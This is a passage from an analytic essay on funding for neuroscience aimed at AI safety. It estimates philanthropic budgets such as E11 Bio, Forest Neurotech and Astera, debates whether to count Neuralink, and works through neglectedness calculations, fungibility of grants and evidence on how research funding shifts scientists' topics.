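E11 Bio's stated purpose has widened to include AI safety. When Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced its support for the first FROs, E11 Bio's stated purpose was to reduce disease and speed up brain science. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* now lists four targets, including simulating the brain's wiring to "power brain-inspired AI and advance AI safety". It names the Schmidts, Fickel, the Hearst Foundations and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation as supporters but doesn't list how much they gave.

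The cost of other FROs gives a rough idea of E11 Bio's budget. Neurotech Futures reports that FROs typically start with $50 million to $100 million for five to seven years, or at most $20 million a year. But it also reports that Convergent has invested $400 million in a dozen FROs, an average of $33 million each. Schmidt Futures (2023) and the investor Ken Griffin committed $50 million to launch two medical FROs, which is $25 million each, or about $4 million a year over seven years. The estimate therefore allows $4 million to $20 million a year for E11 Bio.

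E11 Bio could belong in either the middle or the broad count. It names AI safety as a goal, but at least one of its main sponsors first backed it for other reasons, and how much of its funding came from Fickel is not public. The middle count includes E11 Bio only in its high estimate, while the broad count includes it in both the low and high estimates.

Forest Neurotech, another Convergent FRO, develops an ultrasound device that can sense and influence activity across the whole brain. Convergent Research announced $14 million for Forest from Eric Schmidt, with further support from Griffin, the Bechtel foundation and Fickel. The device is for people with neurological injuries or diseases, so this funding belongs in the broad count. Spread over five to seven years, Schmidt's contribution alone is $2 million to $3 million a year.

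The broad count includes a project only if a donor with a known interest in AI safety supports it. Without that limit, it could include almost any tool for recording neurons, because almost any of them might one day help a safety researcher. Stanford Medicine's *Unraveling mysteries of human behavior* describes a ten-year project on how brains respond to opportunities to act, which the Simons Foundation funds at $8 million a year. One of the project's investigators, Andreas Tolias, leads the Enigma Project and helped write the NeuroAI roadmap. Counting the project because of his involvement would mean also counting every grant held by the roadmap's other scientists. The estimate therefore excludes the Simons project but includes E11 Bio and Forest, which Fickel supports.

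Unfunded proposals are also excluded. The Institute for Progress' *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* proposes a five-year, $150 million FRO, supported by the National Science Foundation, to map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social instincts. Marblestone wants a very similar comparison to find the circuits behind kindness. The FRO would cost $30 million a year, almost nine times the top of the strict count.

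### The yearly totals

The table converts each sum to millions of dollars a year. It assumes even spending over the period.

| Project | Sum and period | Per year | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight neurotechnology | Assumed share of a larger yearly programme | 0.2–1.4 | Strict |
| Unpriced safety work | Allowance | 0–2 | Strict |
| Enigma, from Amaranth | $30 million, assumed 3–5 years | 6–10 | Middle |
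| Astera neuroscience | $600 million over 10 years | 60 | Middle |
| Astera AGI | $1 billion over 10 years | 100 | Shown separately |
| E11 Bio | No published sum, based on other FROs | 4–20 | Middle or broad |
| Forest Neurotech, from Schmidt | $14 million, assumed 5–7 years | 2–3 | Broad |

Adding up every donor's giving would count some of this money several times. Fickel supports Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest. Foresight has funded Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $175,000 for Foresight. The estimate therefore counts money only at the project that spends it. It uses one likely budget for E11 Bio instead of a separate amount for each donor, and excludes general grants to Foresight and Convergent.

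The broad count relies on judgements about the tools that safety researchers want, and some of the people who make those judgements also build the tools or pay for them. For example, the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues has authors from Amaranth, Convergent, E11 Bio and Tolias's group at Stanford.

| Count | Without Astera | With Astera's neuroscience | With both Astera programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
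| Strict | 0.2–3.4 | 0.2–3.4 | 0.2–3.4 |
| Middle | 6–33 | 66–93 | 166–193 |
| Broad | 12–36 | 72–96 | 172–196 |

The column that includes Astera's neuroscience best fits the definition. In that column, the strict count is at most about 0.03% of what NIH spent on neuroscience grants in 2024. The main uncertainties in this count are how much Foresight spends on neurotechnology and how much work such as AE Studio's costs.

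The main uncertainty in the middle count is how to classify Astera's neuroscience programme, which makes up between two-thirds and nine-tenths of that count. The first column suits readers who regard safety as a by-product of the programme. At $60 million a year, the pledge is about a quarter of what the BRAIN Initiative would have in FY2027 if its base funding stayed flat.

The broad count is only slightly higher than the middle one because of the rule for including projects. Counting every private donor that funds tools to study the brain would make it much higher. The count may also miss donors that meet the rule. For example, it includes no money from Protocol Labs, which invests in neurotechnology and neuroAI through its PL Neuro project.

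### Whether to count Neuralink

The tables exclude Neuralink, the brain-implant company co-founded by Elon Musk. Musk has presented it partly as a response to the risks of advanced AI, on the grounds that people with a fast connection to computers might keep pace with AI systems. The company has raised a great deal of money from private investors, so excluding it greatly affects the result.

Merge Labs, a newer company in the same field, shows roughly how large that effect could be. Forest's team helped found it, and it launched in 2026 with $252 million, according to Neurotech Futures. Spread over three years, that would be $84 million a year. Adding this amount to the strict count would raise it from $0.2–3.4 million to $84–87 million, at least 25 times as much. The middle count would roughly double, to $150–177 million. These figures illustrate the problem and are not an estimate of Neuralink's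 spending.

There is a reasonable argument for including Neuralink. Funding counts even if safety is only one of the motives, and Musk has publicly said it is one of his. Foresight's call for neurotechnology proposals includes brain-computer interfaces that help people keep meaningful control over AI. If a $70,000 grant for such a device counts as safety funding, it seems arbitrary to exclude a company that builds one just because the company is bigger or hopes to make a profit. Neuralink's recordings from human brains could also help with several of the roadmap's proposals if outside researchers could get access to them.

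The argument against counting Neuralink's money as safety funding is that the motive test applies to funders, and most of Neuralink's funders are investors who presumably expect a return from medical devices and later consumer products. A founder's hopes for humanity don't make their investment safety funding. McCaleb's case is different because he is both the donor and the person who sets Astera's aims.

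Neuralink's approach to AI safety is also indirect. An implant might help a person use an AI system or compete with it, but would not make the system itself less dangerous. The same objection applies to Foresight's interface grants, but they are part of a programme that selects projects for their effect on AI risk, whereas Neuralink has to choose projects that will eventually support a business.

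A researcher can ask Foresight to pay for an experiment on AI safety, and must publish the code and data if funded. Neuralink's investors have paid for the company's own product development, and it can keep the results private. Counting that investment would make the field look well funded to a donor, even though it adds nothing to the grants available to safety researchers.

The case against counting Neuralink is stronger, mainly because its investors' motives differ so much from Musk's. The same reasoning excludes Merge Labs and the other companies that make brain implants. 25 of these companies had raised more than $700 million in 2026 by the time Neurotech Futures published its tally. Giving more weight to a founder's motive would put Neuralink in the middle count, not the strict one, because its first products are for people with paralysis.

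## What neglectedness means and how to calculate it here

Neglectedness measures how few resources a problem already receives. Donors use it to estimate what one more dollar would achieve, because earlier funders have probably funded the best opportunities already. Safety-motivated neuroscience looks extremely neglected compared with public neuroscience budgets, but how neglected it is depends on which existing spending counts as work on the same problem.

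### Three ratios that multiply

The usual method is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Coefficient Giving created. A more exact version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on their careers, worked it out together with staff from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University group that has since closed. Each factor is a ratio:

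- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

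Suppose a problem receives $10 million a year, solving 1% of it does $2 million worth of good, and a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of it. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it does $200,000 worth of good, or $2 per dollar. If the problem already received $1 billion a year and the other two ratios stayed the same, the same $100,000 would be a 0.01% increase and would do $2,000 worth of good, or $0.02 per dollar.

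The multiplication holds by definition, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, so it can't predict anything without a further assumption about how progress depends on spending. *Against neglectedness* adds that the formula fails for a problem nobody has worked on, because any spending would be an infinite percentage increase.

### Why a marginal dollar is worth k/R

People usually also assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending produces the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, derived this from uncertainty about how hard some problems are. For example, nobody can estimate the difficulty of building an economical fusion reactor even to within a factor of ten.

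He assumed that such a problem is solved completely once total spending reaches some threshold, and not at all before. If nobody knows the threshold's order of magnitude, it is about as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Let x be the lowest plausible threshold and y the highest. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches R is then

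ln(R/x) ÷ ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is the slope of this curve, 1 ÷ (R × ln(y/x)). Multiplying by the value of a solution and collecting everything except R into a constant, k, gives the shortcut: the marginal dollar is worth k/R. A problem that has absorbed ten times as much money offers a tenth as much for the next dollar, if k is the same.

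The formula closely matches the framework. Cotton-Barratt (2014) explains in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* that the value of a solution corresponds to importance and 1/R to neglectedness. The rest, p ÷ ln(y/R), is tractability, where p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. In his quick estimates, he uses yearly spending for R, which works if spending has grown at a steady rate.

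For fusion he guessed $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as today. The result is 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, argues that the same law roughly holds for a research field, which contains many problems instead of one. If difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, researchers solve about the same number of problems with each doubling of resources. Nicholas Rescher reached the same law in 1978 by observing that first-rate discoveries in science accumulated steadily while resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year follows a similar pattern.

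The law is least reliable at the very start and at the end of a field. Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than all the others. Safety-motivated neuroscience is at its start, and a single discovery about human motives could account for most of its value, so k/R is at best a rough guide here.

### Where the $20 billion and the $4 billion come from

The estimate of $20 billion a year for neuroscience worldwide comes from the 2022 essay *Cause Area*. The essay argues for differential neurotechnology development, which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies first. A neurotechnology is any tool that directly observes or changes the state of a nervous system, from an antidepressant to a brain implant.

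The total covers governments and non-profits. NIH is the largest funder, at $5 billion to $10 billion a year. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spends around $100 million a year and the European Research Council around €100 million. China spends hundreds of millions a year. Among the non-profits, the Allen Institute for Brain Science spends about $100 million and the Janelia Research Campus has a budget of about $130 million.

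Excluding China's one-off spending on research centres, these and the essay's smaller items total less than $12 billion a year, even with NIH at the top of its range. The essay doesn't itemise the other $8 billion or so of its $20 billion estimate. It calls that estimate a reasonable lower bound but also allows for an error of 25% in either direction, which gives $15 billion to $25 billion. NIH's neuroscience grants have since grown to $10.5 billion, so the true figure may now be in the upper half of that range.

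The $4 billion covers non-drug neurotechnology for the central nervous system. About $2 billion of it is public and non-profit money, including around $400 million from the BRAIN Initiative, $300 million from non-profits (a generous estimate), and somewhere between hundreds of millions and billions from China. The rest is commercial. One market report, whose quality the essay questions, put investment in such companies at about $850 million in the last quarter of 2021. A full year at that pace would add up to $3.4 billion and bring the total to $5.4 billion, so $4 billion is cautious. The stated margin of error is 50% either way, or $2 billion to $6 billion.

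*Cause Area* presents the $4 billion as part of the $20 billion, but the $4 billion includes company money, which the $20 billion leaves out. Only the $2 billion of public and non-profit money is in both figures.

The essay found almost no spending with the stated aim of building the safest neurotechnologies first. It found no grants or prizes for that purpose and counted only Neuralink, which had by then raised $363 million in six years, or about $60 million a year. The estimates of philanthropy here exclude Neuralink, and without it the 2022 figure was close to zero.

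### The denominator problem

Each of these sums could serve as R. The table applies k/R to several of them with the same k, and sets the value of a dollar at 1 when R includes all neuroscience. The $10 million is an illustrative figure for safety-motivated neuroscience. The strict and middle counts are the philanthropic ranges, and the middle one includes Astera's neuroscience programme.

| Spending that counts as R | Per year | Relative value of one more dollar |
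|---|---|---|
| All neuroscience | $20 billion | 1 |
| Non-drug neurotechnology | $4 billion | 5 |
| BRAIN Initiative, FY2026 | $429 million | 47 |
| Middle count | $66–93 million | 215–303 |
| Illustrative safety-motivated spending | $10 million | 2,000 |
| Strict count | $0.2–3.4 million | 5,900–100,000 |

A dollar could fund the same experiment in the same laboratory in every row, yet its apparent value rises up to 100,000-fold because the problem is labeled differently. As a precaution, 80,000 Hours assumes that a problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, since obscure problems usually attract someone. That rule would cap the last row at 20,000.

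A narrow label is fine as long as it applies to all three ratios. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in quick estimates that use the framework, warns against judging importance by a broad mission and neglectedness by a narrow kind of work. A donor would make this mistake by multiplying the value of solving all of AI safety by the neglectedness of a $10 million field. Neuroscience could solve only part of that problem, however much money it received. The matching measure of importance is the value of what neuroscience could contribute, which is smaller and much harder to estimate.

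The ratios also depend on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Open Philanthropy made that assumption by default for its grantmaking, but in 2021 it used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*. On that curve, the marginal dollar is worth k/R^0.375, and the $10 million field's 2,000-fold advantage would shrink to 17-fold.

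Returns may also diminish more slowly in new fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in young ones. With square-root returns to spending, the 2,000-fold advantage would become 45-fold. A 17-fold or 45-fold advantage is still large, but a modest difference in tractability could cancel it.

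### Counting the useful part of general neuroscience

Choosing between $10 million and $20 billion assumes that general neuroscience contributes either nothing to AI safety or as much per dollar as research designed for it. Neither is plausible. A better measure is

R = S + aP,

where S is safety-motivated spending, P is general neuroscience spending and a is the usable share, the fraction of P that would advance the AI safety question anyway. The marginal safety-motivated dollar is then worth k/(S + aP). Compared with a calculation that ignores general neuroscience, its value falls by a factor of 1 + aP/S.

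If S is $10 million and P is $20 billion, a usable share of 0.05% adds $10 million of relevant work. R doubles, so the value of the marginal dollar halves. A usable share of 1% instead adds $200 million and divides the value by 21.

80,000 Hours addresses the same difficulty in research on ageing. Few organisations study the causes of ageing directly, and most progress probably comes from other biomedical research, which answers related questions and develops better methods. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort under neglectedness and lowers the tractability score to allow for the indirect effort, but it also accepts a weighted measure of effort, such as S + aP. In the example with a 1% share, the first method leaves neglectedness unchanged and lowers tractability 21-fold, because a 1% increase in S raises total relevant effort by less than 0.05%. A donor should use only one of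 the two methods, because using both would count the indirect effort twice.

The next table repeats the calculation for the philanthropic ranges.

| Count | S, $ million | Fall in value if a = 0.05% | Fall in value if a = 1% | R if a = 1%, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.2–3.4 | 4- to 51-fold | 60- to 1,001-fold | 200–203 |
| Illustrative | 10 | 2-fold | 21-fold | 210 |
| Middle | 66–93 | 1.1- to 1.2-fold | 3- to 4-fold | 266–293 |
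| Broad | 72–96 | 1.1-fold | 3- to 4-fold | 272–296 |

The value of a dollar falls most under the strict count because that count includes so little direct spending. At the low end of that count, a usable share of 0.001% is enough to halve the value.

The table also shows that how much the classification of donors matters depends on the usable share of general neuroscience. If that share were zero, the choice between the strict and broad counts could change R by a factor of up to 480. With a usable share of 1%, R is between $200 million and $296 million under either count. The marginal dollar's value then varies by less than half, so it hardly matters whether Astera's programme is counted as safety funding.

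Mixed-motive grants can also count in part. The middle count includes roughly $66 million to $90 million a year from donors with several aims. If a tenth of that money advances AI safety, it adds $7 million to $9 million to the strict count, for a total of about $7 million to $12 million. The tenth is a guess, but it makes the illustrative $10 million a reasonable central case.

Yearly figures may still understate the effect of general neuroscience, because Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on total spending to date. NIH's neuroscience grants grew by about 6% a year between 2008 and 2024. If neuroscience as a whole had always grown at that rate, its past spending would equal about 18 years at today's level, or $360 billion. If safety-motivated neuroscience has received $10 million a year for three years, its own total is $30 million. Counting 0.05% of the $360 billion as usable would add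 $180 million, which cuts the value of the marginal dollar 7-fold, compared with 2-fold using yearly figures. Some old results are out of date, so the right figure is probably between the two.

### Two questions with different usable shares

The usable share depends on the question. The first example is mapping the circuits that feed the brain's dopamine neurons, which the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues relies on to work out what the brain's learning optimises. Health agencies have their own reasons to study reward, since drugs of abuse act on it. *Cause Area* reports estimates of the economic cost of substance abuse in the United States ranging from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and NIH has institutes dedicated to alcohol and drug research.

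A usable share of 1% for this question would be $200 million a year worldwide, less than half of the BRAIN Initiative's FY2026 budget. That is a plausible amount for research on reward circuits, though much of that research will concern treatments and be of little use to AI researchers.

The second question is whether an AI system with a reward system modelled on human social instincts would stay kind as it kept learning. The answer would not directly help patients, and government funders such as NIH choose neurotechnology projects partly by weighing risks and benefits for patients. *Cause Area* also found almost no neurotechnologists working on AI safety. If one team happened to study the question, at $1 million a year, the usable share would be 0.005%.

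S must also include only the safety funding for the question being assessed, because safety donors spread their money over many questions. Suppose the dopamine circuits and the artificial social instincts each receive $1 million of safety-motivated funding. R is then $1 million plus $200 million for the dopamine circuits, and $1 million plus $1 million for the artificial social instincts. With the same k, the next dollar is worth about 100 times as much on the artificial social instincts.

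However, the two questions are unlikely to have the same k. Nobody can copy human social instincts into an AI system without knowing how they work, and the cell atlases and circuit maps that would help come mostly from general neuroscience. In R = S + aP, general research is a substitute for safety research, so more of one makes the other less valuable. But where safety researchers need general research as an input, more general research can also raise k.

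These shares are assumptions, but AI safety researchers could roughly estimate the real ones by reading a random sample of neuroscience grants, without seeing who funded them, and marking those that would advance a particular question. If grants were of equal size and 1% of them were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain no relevant grants only about 5% of the time. Finding none would therefore be good evidence against a share as high as 1%. It would be weak evidence against a share of 0.05%, because the sample would then contain none 86% of the time. Even a 0.05% share matters a great deal for a small field.

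### AE Studio's case for neglected approaches

AE Studio argues for neglected approaches without calculating R. Its argument applies to AI alignment in general, but the company came to alignment from brain-computer interfaces, and neuroscience inspires some of its projects. Shallow Review's summary of this agenda, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, estimates that 15 people work on it full time.

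The argument starts from the claim that today's methods are unlikely to be enough. AE Studio holds that training with human feedback and similar techniques shape how a model behaves without aligning the underlying model. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that fewer than one in ten of the roughly 125 alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed expect current methods to solve alignment before AGI.

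Some experts have become more optimistic since then. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. AE Studio's conclusion still holds, because a donor who sees even a modest chance that current methods will fail has a reason to fund alternatives, though that reason is weaker than it seemed in 2024.

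AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* also claims that the space of plausible approaches is vast and mostly unexplored, while talent and money go to a few agendas that most of the field accepts. It again cites the company's survey, whose respondents didn't think current research adequately covers the plausible approaches.

However, a field may be small because informed people considered and rejected it. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about its beneficiaries. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* likewise warns that researchers may already have tried an approach and dropped it, in which case the low current spending does not show the long history of discouraging results.

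AE Studio, for example, began work on brain-computer interfaces in 2021, hoping that smarter humans could help solve alignment. By its own account, it decided after the release of GPT-3 and its successors that the interfaces probably wouldn't arrive in time, and turned to alignment research. A donor who looked only at how little money remained in the interface approach would miss why an early supporter had moved on.

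Reasons for rejecting a field can also become outdated. In a comment on *Cause Area*, a former brain-interface researcher wrote that the field had been stuck for about 15 years. Scar tissue forms around implanted electrodes, so the device needs stronger signals, which cause more scarring. The essay's author replied that minimally invasive ultrasound, electrodes placed through blood vessels and light-sensitive cell therapies all avoid such barriers, and that none of them existed 15 years earlier. A donor can check a dispute like this by asking specialists why they left and whether the obstacle is still there, which can't be determined from the size of the field.

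AE Studio concludes that funders should take "many shots on goal" because the space of approaches is unexplored. Each approach may have only a small chance of success, but trying many makes it much more likely that at least one works. If 20 approaches each have an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

Approaches from neuroscience aren't independent, though. Marblestone warns that Byrnes's theory matters mainly if general AI turns out to have a brain-like design. Suppose the chance of that is 30%, all 20 approaches depend on it, and each would then have a 10% chance of success. Each still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 46% to 26%, and adding more approaches that depend on the same assumption could never raise it above 30%. A portfolio with fewer shared assumptions would do better, so the argument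 is stronger for mixing neuroscience with other neglected approaches than for neuroscience alone.

The same example shows why neglectedness is no evidence of tractability. 80,000 Hours describes ageing as highly neglected partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* partly answers this objection by arguing that, with logarithmic returns, most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, raising the spending that might be needed to solve a problem from 100 times the present total to a million times cuts tractability only threefold, because the formula uses the logarithm of that amount. Under these assumptions, a field that was 2,000 times more neglected would still score 20 times higher after a 100-fold penalty for difficulty.

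The answer fails if there is no feasible plan, or if the approach probably can't work. The probability of eventual success, p, isn't inside the logarithm, so a p that is 2,000 times lower cancels the whole advantage. Timing matters in the same way, because a result that arrives after the important decisions about advanced AI does little for safety, however few people worked on it. *Cause Area* estimated in 2022 that neurotechnologies then in development would need 10 to 20 years of concerted effort before they could meaningfully help AI safety.

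AE Studio's last claim is that researchers can find out quickly which ideas are real if they have engineers, managers and computing power. This suits its own projects. One of them, self-other overlap, borrows an idea from human social behaviour and trains an AI system to represent itself and others in similar ways. Engineers can test it on existing models without recording from a single neuron. Cheap tests also limit the cost of being wrong about the other premises, since a donor can stop after a failure. (AE Studio favours methods that make models more capable as well as better aligned, which brings a risk of harm if they speed up AI more than they make it safe.)

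For research that needs animals, microscopes or scanners, returns per dollar may rise until a project reaches a minimum scale. Half the money for a comparative map of five mammals' brains may yield much less than half the knowledge. Cotton-Barratt describes such a case, in which a task of unknown difficulty has a predictable part with a known cost. Nothing can succeed until someone pays that cost, so the first dollars have almost no chance of solving the problem on their own. k/R therefore overstates their value most where R is smallest.

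80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are unusual across a whole problem area and possible only at very small scales. Even at those scales, the first experiments can be valuable because they show whether a larger investment makes sense. *Cause Area* suggests a workshop where AI safety researchers and neurotechnologists would plan experiments to test some of Byrnes's hypotheses. The workshop would cost tens of thousands of dollars, less than a thousandth of the $150 million that the Institute for Progress proposes for mapping the five brains, and could help a donor judge whether the maps are worth funding.

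## Whether safety money keeps its purpose inside a large field

The formula k/R assumes that a safety donor's dollar pays for extra safety research. But a neuroscience laboratory may keep every promise to the donor and still do little more safety research than it would have done without the money.

The argument for this worry is that laboratories follow the priorities of their main funders and of the scientists who review their applications and papers, and that a small grant doesn't change those priorities. If both are true, safety money buys more of what the field already does.

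The second premise is easy to accept for the field as a whole. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2008 NIH paid for 28% of US medical research and all foundations together paid for 4%. Safety-motivated neuroscience, strictly counted, receives at most $3.4 million a year, which is too little to change NIH's priorities. But a donor may only need to change what one laboratory does for a few years, and if a grant can do that, the conclusion doesn't follow.

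### What a $1 million grant adds

Fungibility is the extent to which a recipient can use a grant for work it would have done anyway, freeing other money for its own priorities. Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $1 million to study the circuits behind social behaviour in mice, and the laboratory would have done 60% of that work with public money. The laboratory completes the whole study and reports on it honestly, but the donor has funded only $400,000 of new safety work, before overheads. The other $600,000 frees public money for the laboratory's next project, such as a study of autism.

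Crowding out is a similar effect between funders. Here it means that private money replaces public money, as when an agency drops a topic because a donor already supports it. Economists more often study whether public money replaces private money.

Research for one aim sometimes serves another, and this spillover partly makes up for these losses. If 1% of the autism study also helped with the safety question, the donor would in effect get $6,000 of the $600,000 back.

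Overheads, which a university charges for shared costs such as buildings, utilities and administrators, reduce the sum further. The university adds them as a percentage of a project's direct costs, which include salaries, animals and supplies. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2012) gives overheads of about 68% for grants charged at the federal rate and none for gifts. Many foundations pay 10% to 15%.

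The table shows what $1 million buys on each of these terms if the laboratory would have done 60% of the work anyway. The calculation applies the rate to all direct costs, although universities usually exempt large equipment from it.

| Terms | Direct costs | New safety work | Price of $1 of new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift without overheads | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $2.50 |
| Foundation grant at 15% | $870,000 | $348,000 | $2.88 |
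| Grant at a federal rate of 68% | $595,000 | $238,000 | $4.20 |

A university's building costs are the same even when a foundation pays a low overhead rate. The university covers the difference from its own funds, so it may prefer a federal grant to a foundation grant of the same size. That could change if federal rates fell. NIH announced a 15% cap on its rates in 2025, which would cut biomedical funding by $4 billion a year if it held up in court, according to the Institute for Progress's *American science should take a lot more risks*.

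Even a cost of $4.20 is small compared with the differences in neglectedness. The illustrative $10 million field had a 2,000-fold advantage over general neuroscience under logarithmic returns, and a 17-fold advantage if returns diminish more slowly. Fungibility alone would cancel the 17-fold advantage only if the laboratory would have done 94% of the work without the donation, and the 2,000-fold advantage only if it would have done 99.95%. Fungibility is therefore decisive only when a donor pays for work that would almost all have happened anyway, such as a connectome that a laboratory had already planned and could fund.

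### The price of a new direction

The first premise has good support. About 180 standing committees, each with its own scientific topic, score most applications to NIH. In the period Azoulay and colleagues studied, each institute funded its applications in order of rank until its budget ran out, with occasional exceptions. A laboratory that depends on this system has to propose work that specialists in an existing topic will rank highly. The Institute for Progress cites studies that found such committees are cautious and penalise innovative ideas.

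In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured how much money it takes to get scientists to work outside their usual subjects. He used NIH's targeted calls for applications, which each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years (Myers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, 2019).

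He then estimated, from scientists' decisions about which calls to enter, that a scientist would expect about $4 million to take on a project that differed by 30% from earlier work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes another version of the result from a draft of the paper, in which a change of one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

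One standard deviation is a small step. In the paper's appendix, Myers describes a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The closest possible next project is a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. One standard deviation further away is a trial, also in rhesus monkeys, of a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimates that the scientist would need four times the funding to find the DNA vaccine trial as attractive as the dengue trial.

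At $1 million a year each, the illustrative budget of $10 million would shift the research of ten scientists by one standard deviation. Myers's $4 million is 40 to 130 times the Foresight Institute's typical grant of $30,000 to $100,000. The step from mouse social behaviour to reward systems for AI is also probably longer than the step from dengue to a relative of HIV.

However, these prices are for typical scientists, and a safety donor can start with the most willing. The similarity of a grant's topic to a scientist's earlier work affects whether they apply far more than money does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A few neuroscientists, such as Zador, already write about AI alignment, and they should need much less persuasion.

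A donor can also offer scientists guaranteed funding. At the 13% success rate for standard NIH project grants in FY2025, a guaranteed $1 million is worth as much on average as the chance to compete for $7.7 million. It also saves scientists time, because they report spending up to 44% of their time writing grant applications and reports, according to the Institute for Progress.

The fading effect matters less to a donor who wants a particular dataset in three years, because the laboratory can return to its old subjects afterwards. If the goal is a lasting research community, a single round of grants probably won't be enough. Myers also found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

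His results therefore contradict the strongest version of the dilution argument. Laboratories change what they study when paid to, but only temporarily and at a high price. His evidence comes from NIH calls on health topics, so the price of moving laboratories towards AI safety is still unknown.

### How far results travel

Safety money spent on a laboratory's other priorities would still be useful if general neuroscience often helped with AI safety. There is some evidence from medicine on how much research in one field helps another.

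Azoulay and colleagues studied how NIH funding affected the number of patents that companies obtained. They divided NIH's research into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year, and looked at grant applications close to the cut-off for funding. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it, so a research area that happens to have more of them above it gets extra money that doesn't reflect its promise.

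An extra $10 million in research funding produced about 2.7 more private-sector patents. Separate estimates, which don't add up to that total, put the increase at 1.4 patents in the disease area that funded the research and 2.2 in others. More than half of the patents were therefore for diseases other than the intended one. A grant's stated aim also made little difference to whether it led to patents. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that 35% of disease-oriented grants did, compared with 30% of the rest.

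This supports the idea that general neuroscience has some value for AI safety, but the study's proportion can't be applied to AI safety. All the patents in the study are in medicine and biotechnology, where different diseases often share the same biology. Companies also employ people to search the literature for results they can turn into drugs. Few people read neuroscience papers to find something useful for AI safety, so a relevant result could easily go unnoticed. For example, a study of social reward in voles might describe the circuit that Byrnes is looking for, but the researchers would have no reason to tell him.

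The same study found no sign that NIH money had merely replaced companies' own research. If it had, the total number of related patents wouldn't have risen. But the study didn't test whether private money displaces public money, which is what a safety donor has to worry about.

### Donors mostly follow public money

If donors usually looked for gaps in funding, they would run little risk of paying for work that would have happened anyway. Murray examined whether they do at the 50 American universities with the largest research budgets, where philanthropy and endowment income provided almost 30% of research funds. She sorted gifts of more than $10 million from 2005 to 2011 by subject and compared them with federal funding in 2008.

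| Share of research money | Large gifts | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Applied fields, including medicine | 73% | 56% |
| Medicine alone | 57% | 35% |
| Life sciences | 15% | 26% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computing | 4% | 14% |

Donors gave an even larger share of their money to medicine than the government did, and a smaller share to the basic sciences. Murray concludes that most donors add to fields that are already well funded. A typical example is David Koch's $100 million gift to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for cancer research, which already had strong federal support. But the gift changed how the research was organised, bringing biologists and engineers into one institute with 40 laboratories.

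Her comparison leaves out smaller gifts and independent medical centres. It also uses very broad fields, and she points out that totals for such fields can hide a donor who fills a narrow gap, as the Gates Foundation did with malaria. The same applies to a safety donor in neuroscience, because the field is well funded but some questions in it get almost no money.

In another of her examples, Harvard scientists turned to private donors after President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001. A $5 million challenge grant helped raise $40 million in less than two years. Those scientists already wanted to do the research and lacked only the money, whereas a safety donor in neuroscience may first have to find people who want to do the work.

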